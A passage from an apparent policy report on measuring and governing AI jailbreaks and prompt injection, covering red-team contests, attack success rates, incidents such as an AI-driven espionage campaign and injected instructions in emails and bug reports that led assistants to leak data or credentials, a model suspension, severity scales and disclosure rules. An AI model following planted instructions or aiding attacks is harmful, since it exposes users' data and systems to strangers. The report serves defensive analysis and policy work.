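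resilience gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack.

The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smallest models, which have 31 billion parameters or fewer. This implies an average close to zero for the five larger models.

Larger open-weight models can still be unsafe. A model that answers most harmful prompts without a jailbreak can have a gap of zero, because a jailbreak can add few unsafe answers. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with a jailbreak than without one, possibly because the jailbreak's style triggered refusals or because the models misinterpreted the disguised request. Maple and colleagues also found that their automatic graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, the opposite of the main error in FAR.AI's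 test. A legal standard based on the gap alone would be a mistake, because a vendor could meet it with a model that was equally dangerous with and without a jailbreak.

### Public contests

Contests bring in far more attackers than an institute can employ. In a 2025 contest run by Gray Swan and UK AISI, people tried to make AI agents break rules set by their developers. VentureBeat reports that the contest included 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and that every model failed at least once. UK AISI puts the number of vulnerabilities at 62,000, or about one for every 29 attacks.

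An organiser's talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, adds that attacks that worked on one model also worked on others 15 to 50% of the time, depending on the model. Switching vendors after an attack may therefore not help a deployer like the email firm. This overlap also makes one vendor's discovery of a weakness useful to its competitors, which is a reason to require vendors to share such discoveries.

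Gray Swan reopened its contest site in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts in a contest held from November 16 to 27, and that 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

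Only 1,179 of the participants broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. People reuse attacks that work, so the 2.8% isn't the chance that a new attack will succeed. Because most participants never succeeded, a random group of volunteers is a poor substitute for the "skilled testers" that a law might require a model to withstand.

Gray Swan also runs its own tests of newly released models, using attacks from the contests. Its November reports give the chance that a single attempt gets help with weapons:

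| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These models are newer than those in FAR.AI's comparison, and the gap between OpenAI and Google looks much smaller here. But the two measures are different, since a model could answer 3% of attempts even if no single jailbreak worked on 75% of requests.

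### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Few attackers stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

On a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, a single strong attack against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. VentureBeat presents these as coding results, apparently by mistake, since Anthropic's system card lists the benchmark under tool use and covers coding separately.

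Independent attempts would have succeeded much more often:

| Attempts | Reported | If all attempts were independent | If 63% of targets were breakable, with a 7.5% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The formula goes wrong because it treats every target as equally easy. If attackers can instead never break 37% of the targets and have a 7.5% chance per attempt on the rest, the predicted figures, in the last column, match the reported ones almost exactly. Other mixtures of easy and hard targets would fit too, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the targets are unbreakable. But it suggests that a deployer could gain more from finding out which tasks are easy to attack than from a small improvement in the average.

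Later attempts can also build on earlier ones. VentureBeat reports that in a test by the company Promptfoo, the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack continued over several turns of conversation. An attacker making independent attempts, each with a 4.3% chance of success, would need about 35 to have a 78.5% chance of succeeding at least once, but one who learns from each refusal probably needs fewer.

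A single-attempt success rate is therefore not enough to estimate the risk from persistent attackers. Vendors could reasonably be required to publish results for one, ten and a hundred attempts, which would add little work because they need to run the attempts anyway. Deployers can also make repetition harder. If the email firm's assistant stops reading messages from a sender after three suspected injections, that sender won't get a hundred tries, though an attacker can open new email accounts.

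### Models that hold in one test and fall in another

Fable 5 has both failed and passed outside tests. It was suspended in June 2026 over a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. In July, the model withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. By then Anthropic had blocked the reported technique, and FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks rather than any single success.

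*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) explains much of the difference. It tested Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if at least four of five AI judges considered the answer harmful. Fixed disguises succeeded in only 17 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%). The success rate was 5.0% when a second model kept revising its attack in response to Fable 5's answers. FAR.AI used roughly the first kind of attack and left out the second, which Fable 5 was noticeably worse at resisting.

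The same distinction helps reconcile Anthropic's results with UK AISI's. Attackers found no universal jailbreak when Anthropic tested its newer classifiers. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on biological weapons had also uncovered new universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's result applies only to particular people using particular tools against one version of the system. Vendors that claim "no universal jailbreak" should always give those details, and a law could require them to.

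The ChatGPT model that the institute broke in about six hours was probably GPT-5.5, which withstood FAR.AI's attacks a few weeks later. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described the commonly used robustness tests as saturated, meaning that OpenAI's latest models score too well for the tests to show further improvement. Such a score is at least as much evidence that the test has become too easy as that the model is safe. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* advertises its benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that claim, but if it is true, a buyer who relied on any other known benchmark would have seen a perfect score.

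A successful attack proves that a weakness existed, while a failed attack shows only that one approach didn't work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that testing a model with its safeguards on gives only a lower bound on the harm it could do. They want companies to test the model without safeguards as well. If it can't give useful help with a weapon even then, a jailbreak matters much less. Outside testers usually have access only to the public version, so vendors would have to run this test themselves or give an independent body special access.

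### When a newer version is weaker

A new version of a model isn't always harder to attack than the last. Timm and colleagues found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3 when they chose attacks at random. Grok 4.5 did better in biology, where the number found with expert help fell from ten to zero, but it did no better in the other four domains and sometimes did worse. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, which suggests that xAI has improved since.

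Franco found that resistance to attack fell more sharply at Anthropic. Across the two kinds of attack used on all three of the company's tested models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. The biggest change was in attacks that make a single persuasive request and never revise it, which succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1.

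Part of the overall difference comes from how often the models answered. Fable 5 replied to 56% of the prompts and Fable 5.1 to 76%. Among prompts that got a reply, repeated revision succeeded at fairly similar rates, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The rates for persuasive requests still differed widely, at 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco also used a different attacking model in the later round, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

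Fable 5.1 improved on requests that endanger children, where the success rate of repeated revision fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A vendor that retested only this category after the update would have reported an improvement and missed the decline elsewhere. A duty to test before release should therefore apply to minor updates as well as new models, and cover every category in which the vendor claims protection.

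## Incidents after release and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Tests measure how easily someone could attack a model successfully, but not how often people do so or what damage they cause. Most evidence of that comes from vendors' and security researchers' published reports on real attacks.

### Misuse that Anthropic caught

One of the most detailed records, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. It summarises what each user did with Claude and matches those actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

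Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. About two-thirds of them (560) used Claude to develop malware, and 84% used it to avoid detection. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

Anthropic devised the risk score, which adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Someone who writes working malware can therefore score quite highly even if they are not known to have released it. This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first, but a high score doesn't mean that the attack had a victim.

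The share of accounts with a score of medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers are active in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 200 of the low-risk group in both halves, but goes from catching 100 of the higher-risk group to catching 250, the higher-risk share of banned accounts rises from 33% to 56%, although the attackers haven't changed.

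The most serious case in the study is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted and made public in November 2025. The attackers, whom the company calls GTG-1002, built software around Claude Code that let it carry out much of the operation without human direction. They got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They disguised their purpose and split the work into requests that each looked innocent, exploiting a weakness that Glukhov and colleagues had described in 2023.

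All the safeguards that failed here were the vendor's. Claude did the work despite its safety training, and Anthropic's monitoring stopped the campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Counting suspicious techniques wouldn't have helped much, because several low-risk users used more than GTG-1002's 30. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and probes, and it is developing ways to detect an agent that runs many stages of an attack by itself. It has also added classifiers that block prohibited requests in real time on its most capable models, and a verification programme for security professionals who need help with riskier tasks.

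Evidence from outside the vendors is much patchier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models to troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. They also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. Such reports are hard to act on because vendors can't tell which safeguard to fix unless a report names the model and the technique. If the group runs an open-weight model, no vendor can fix the safeguards on that copy.

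### Prompt injection in real products

In 2025 the security firm Aim Security described a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An outsider could send an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot could read the email and leak confidential data through a link, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, and its controls on links did not block the leak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

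Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI was the vendor and Microsoft was the deployer. The model had followed a stranger's instructions, which is a failure of OpenAI's training, but Microsoft could close the leak without waiting for a better model.

Cline, which makes a coding assistant, used an agent built on Claude to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions planted in a report could lead to the theft of the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Someone else then stole the credentials and, in February 2026, published an altered version of the software that installed another program on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it some eight hours later.

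The main failure was giving an agent that reads text from strangers enough access to put Cline's release process at risk, which breaks the rule David C recommends. Cline removed the agent and replaced the credentials, and no change to Claude was necessary.

### What the records miss

These records can prove that a kind of attack happens, but not how often. Guru and colleagues studied only accounts that Anthropic had caught, and only those with enough detail to classify. They don't separate users who jailbroke Claude from users whose requests it answered without a jailbreak, so the study can't show how many attacks got past a working safeguard. It also can't include anyone who used another company's model or ran a model on their own hardware.

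Prompt injection incidents are probably even harder to count. When a hijacked email assistant forwards an invoice, the log shows the customer's assistant using the customer's account. The customer may never notice, and a firm that does may choose not to disclose it. Infosecurity Magazine's headline about the OWASP list referred to "limited incidents", which could mean that attackers find easier ways to steal data or that victims don't know what happened. A vendor shouldn't get much credit for a short list of known incidents unless it can show that it would have detected others.

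### From release to suspension

In June 2026, a government took Claude Fable 5, a leading model, off the market over a jailbreak. The jailbreak had no known victim, and there was no agreed way to judge how serious it was.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, for thousands of hours in total, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

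*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out, however, that Fable 5's own model card describes a jailbreak that UK AISI developed within hours for single exchanges and extended to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently didn't consider it universal.

On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

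Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that it didn't describe. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

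The Commerce Department, which administers export controls, issued the order. CNAS describes it as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called it an escalation and advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. If a firm like the one with the email assistant depends on one model, its product can stop working on a Friday evening because of a flaw unrelated to email.

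### The arguments over the order

The government made most of its case through unnamed officials. One told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because they didn't reach the level of Mythos. A bypass that would be unimportant on a weaker model could therefore matter a great deal on this one. CNAS also quotes officials describing the source as a "highly credible trusted partner".

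Anthropic's reaction seems to have mattered as much as the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. CNAS reports that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately do either.

A reasonable argument for pausing first is that nobody knows on the first day how much a new technique can do, and an attacker could use the following days to find out. But a vendor can do little in 90 minutes about a threat that nobody will describe to it. Anthropic had also told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company.

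Anthropic published an objection the same evening, mainly disputing how serious the jailbreak was. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a small number of minor software flaws that were already known. Other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks of this kind, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

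Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, agreed with Anthropic about the jailbreak. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She said she was the only outside expert to have read the report, according to Lyons (2026) in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*. She has a strong reputation, but hers is only one opinion, and Anthropic gave her the report.

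Anthropic's later tests support her. The company found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, barring foreigners from using Fable did little to deny them this ability.

In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic mentioned on June 30 but not in its first statement. The company described the whole episode as routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Yet its own list of uses puts developing exploits in the high-risk category, which the classifiers are supposed to block but in this case did not. The practical danger was probably small, because every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

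On the published evidence, this looks like a real failure with minor consequences, and withdrawing the model from everyone looks disproportionate. That judgement depends heavily on tests by the model's own developer, which wanted the suspension lifted. CNAS still described the severity as contested on June 26, two weeks after the order.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the new classifier described earlier. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an 18-day ban.

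When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

- *Early access.* Government partners can test models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them.
- *Information.* Anthropic will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs. It will also join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities created by an executive order of June 2.
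- *Research.* Dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power will go to joint work on AI security.
- *A common standard.* Anthropic will work with the government and its competitors on voluntary security and evaluation rules for vendors of the most capable models.

Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, partly a continuation of existing work, and didn't describe them as legal conditions for lifting the order. They are hard to enforce as written. "Quickly" could mean two hours or two weeks, and the June dispute was largely about how quickly a vendor should act. The announcement also doesn't specify who decides whether a jailbreak is "significant".

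A person familiar with the matter told Axios the episode had created a "de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said future models at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. That could be a reasonable rule, but a vendor can't prepare for it without knowing which jailbreaks would lead to another order.

### A scale for severity

With its Glasswing partners, who include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic drafted a scale for answering that question, at least for cyberattacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic calculates the level by adding scores on four criteria:

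- *Capability gain:* how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- *Breadth:* how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponization:* how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability:* how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

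A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if they think the formula understates the danger.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a scale that runs from CJS-0, such as a harmless example of SQL injection that anyone could find in a tutorial, to CJS-4, such as a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

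One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that a huge number of programs used to keep logs. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it. The capability gain would be high, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then. If the technique worked only on that one flaw, it would score zero for breadth. The other two scores would depend on how much skill the jailbreak took and whether it was public.

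The formula might therefore give a fairly modest total for what would have been a disaster. The level can be raised in such a case, since Anthropic lists the discovery of a new and critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

If the same jailbreak got a model to find Log4Shell today, the level would be CJS-0, even though the model would behave exactly as it did in 2021. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so an attacker would gain no capability.

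By this rule the Amazon jailbreak would also get CJS-0, provided Anthropic's tests of other models are right. The scale in effect formalizes Anthropic's side of the argument. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new shouldn't be a reason to shut down a product, but the score depends heavily on what the researcher happened to demonstrate. A technique tried only on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and a responsible researcher may have stopped before finding out. Before a jailbreak is scored zero, someone should have to try the technique on the most dangerous tasks the model can do.

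Another difficulty is that the score depends on competitors. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking the safer model falls, possibly to zero. The lower score correctly measures the extra danger, but a legal duty based on it would let the least careful vendor reduce what other vendors have to do.

### What software security learned about scoring

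Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, welcomes the attempt but warns that CVSS has been a poor guide to which flaws to repair first. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer is reachable. The newsletter cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that considers more of this context.

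The same problem applies to jailbreaks. A technique that works on a customer service chatbot may produce an embarrassing screenshot, while the same technique on an agent that controls a company's servers could shut the company down. Both get the same score under Anthropic's four criteria. The vendor often can't know which case applies, because the deployer decides what the model can reach. A vendor's score is therefore useful to the email firm as a warning, but the firm still has to work out what the jailbreak could do in its own product.

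Resilient Cyber also objects to vendors running a scale that grades their own models, and would prefer a body such as OWASP. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the newsletter's author discloses that he is one of its founding members. The objection is still a good one, because the same jailbreak could mean a few days' work for a vendor or 18 days without its best product, depending on the score.

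### CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum

CNAS proposes that the government do the scoring, through a permanent process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity. They would also meet vendors every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

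| | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Number of people who can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long agent tasks | No separate criterion | Depth |
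| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks | Any, including weapons |
| Who assesses it | The vendor, for its own response | CAISI and the NSA |
| Result | A level from 0 to 4 | A graded response |

Depth is a useful addition because it distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that keeps working while an agent carries out a long task. GTG-1002 used no more techniques than many minor attackers, but it was dangerous because it could link them together and let the model run on its own. A jailbreak that lasted only one exchange would have been of little use to it.

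CNAS asks the government to match its response to the risk, but doesn't combine its criteria into a number. The responses escalate from repairing the specific jailbreak to changing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with a verified identity and, finally, withdrawing the model from the public. CNAS also suggests defending the likely targets, for example by helping to secure their systems. The government went straight to an order that shut the model down. Under this scheme, the response would have been a repair, if Anthropic's description of the Amazon report is accurate.

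The process CNAS proposed might have helped more than the criteria. The main factual question in June was whether other models could do the same thing, and Anthropic had to answer it on its own behalf. An answer from CAISI would have been much more convincing. But the government that issued the order would also run CNAS's process, so a vendor might reasonably want a way to appeal.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four criteria. A common scale would let a government compare reports about different models, and competitors are more likely to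 accept one from the Forum than one from Anthropic alone. But the proposal doesn't answer Resilient Cyber's objection, because the vendors would still write the rules for grading themselves.

### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

A vendor can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about, and tests before release don't find them all. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that others found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

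Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe how difficult it can be to report such a discovery. Both have an interest in the subject, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for vendors, and Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored. But much of their evidence comes from the vendors' own published rules.

By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run programmes that pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The vendor then grades the report by criteria the researcher can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

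In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly blacked-out evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. A reasonable standard of care would almost certainly require more, since reading such an email takes little effort and xAI had published the address for such reports.

Google considers a reporting programme the wrong solution because repairing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on two feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both. The first, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, does not confirm that anyone has received the report. The second, a legal complaint form, expressly promises no action. Neither has a field for describing the technique, so a researcher can report a single bad answer but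 not a method that could produce many more.

They also dispute that repairs take long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in under three weeks supports them. Google is right that blocking one reported technique doesn't make a model robust, and the proofs suggest that the work will never be finished. But that is a poor reason not to accept reports, because software companies accept bug reports without expecting to find every bug.

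Fear of lawsuits may also explain the silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that vendors have an incentive to leave reports unanswered, because acknowledging one creates a record that the vendor knew about the danger, which someone suing it could use. A legal duty to acknowledge reports would largely remove this incentive.

### Confidentiality terms

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires applicants to sign a non-disclosure agreement to join. Participants may reveal that the programme exists, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, they can't disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

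Vendors have good reason to keep some of this secret. An attacker could use a published jailbreak for biological weapons before the vendor fixes it. Secrecy may also be useful for longer than with ordinary software flaws. Even after a vendor blocks a technique, a variation might still work, and the original might work on a competitor's model, as some attacks in the Gray Swan contest did.

The last point also counts against the agreements. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models and a researcher reports it to one, the other two need to know about it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the terms don't clearly allow the researcher to tell them. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary security flaws in its systems, Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to every AI company affected. There is no obvious reason to make it easier for researchers to tell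 competitors about a website flaw than about a jailbreak that yields information on nerve agents.

Moussouris has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it. Some researchers apparently won't sign one. After OpenAI announced a biology programme for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their reports, and one said the agreement was too much to ask. Researchers who stay out may instead publish their discoveries on social media, which leaves everyone except attackers worse off.

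Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 has much better terms, but it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can tell other vendors, and they can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the programme because of the pressure after the suspension, not because cyberattacks are a greater danger than biological weapons. Anthropic has still shown that a vendor can operate on these terms.

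They propose similar terms for every category. An agreement would keep harmful answers and complete prompts confidential, but a researcher could describe the work in general terms after the repair or a fixed period. It would also allow reports to governments and other affected vendors. This would keep secret what could help an attacker while letting the public learn that a safeguard failed.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, tell all affected vendors at once and publish how long each vendor takes to fix the problem. The CERT Coordination Center has been a similar body for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports about AI systems to CERT. Vendors don't have to take part, so the tool's value will depend on whether they respond.

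### How fast a vendor should repair

Nobody has set a standard repair time for jailbreaks. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally wait a few months before publishing a flaw. Vendors of hosted models can usually act faster, because they can change a classifier on their own servers and protect every user at once. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has given no response times for less severe jailbreaks.

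A short deadline can lead a vendor to block legitimate requests, because the quickest way to stop a new technique is often to block everything that resembles it. Programmers ran into this problem after Anthropic's repair of Fable 5. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. A deadline for stopping a serious jailbreak would therefore work better with a second, longer deadline for reducing the false positives that the repair causes.

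Vendors also need to find out whether anyone used a jailbreak before they repaired it, which they can do only if they have kept records. Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy caused real problems with customers. A law firm or hospital may have good reasons to refuse. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an alternative that the company introduced for businesses in September, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. This protects confidential documents better, but if the monitor misses an attack, the vendor may have no conversation left to examine when a researcher reports the technique a week later.

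## What statutes, codes and official standards require

When Anthropic repaired Fable 5, no published rule specified how good the repair had to be. Most laws on advanced AI require a vendor to test its models, document how it will handle dangerous ones and report serious harm. They let the vendor decide how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough, and few mention prompt injection. China is the exception, with an official standard that sets percentages for how often a service must refuse.

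### The EU's AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for vendors cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model falls in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, contains the main duties. A vendor must evaluate its model by methods "reflecting the state of the art", including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It must also mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that vendors should do this testing particularly before the model first goes on the market, and that the testers can be internal or independent.

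A vendor violates Article 55 if it doesn't test its model or if it ignores the results, but a successful jailbreak isn't a violation in itself.

Article 55 doesn't mention jailbreaks, but Recital 115 of the Act lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things that cybersecurity protection should take into account, along with leaks and theft of the model. A regulator could reasonably read that phrase as covering jailbreaks, though recitals only help courts interpret the Act and create no duties of their own. The recital's examples of protection are measures such as securing weights and servers and controlling access to them, none of which makes a model better at refusing.

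Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems in both Article 55 and Article 15, which covers high-risk systems. The text of Article 15 requires robustness as well as cybersecurity, while that of Article 55 requires only cybersecurity, even though many other products depend on the models it covers.

Prompt injection comes under Article 55 of the EU AI Act only if it poses a systemic risk, meaning one that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The theft of one customer's invoices wouldn't qualify, but an attack that worked on thousands of products built on the same model might.

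### High-risk systems and the postponed date

Article 15 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It binds the company that provides the finished system, which may have built it on another company's model.

The article requires systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ...". Its best-known phrase, "as resilient as possible", applies to errors and faults, not attacks. The wording on third parties describes prompt injection well, since a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is a third party trying to alter the system's output. It describes jailbreaks less well, because the attacker is a user whom the system is meant to serve. A later sentence calls for countermeasures, but only "where appropriate", against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which could include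 both attacks.

The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require the same for attack success rates. An employer would therefore learn how often the software misjudges an honest CV, but not how often a doctored one succeeds in manipulating its output.

The high-risk rules, including Article 15, don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary email assistant isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 15 will probably never apply to the email firm.

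### The Code of Practice

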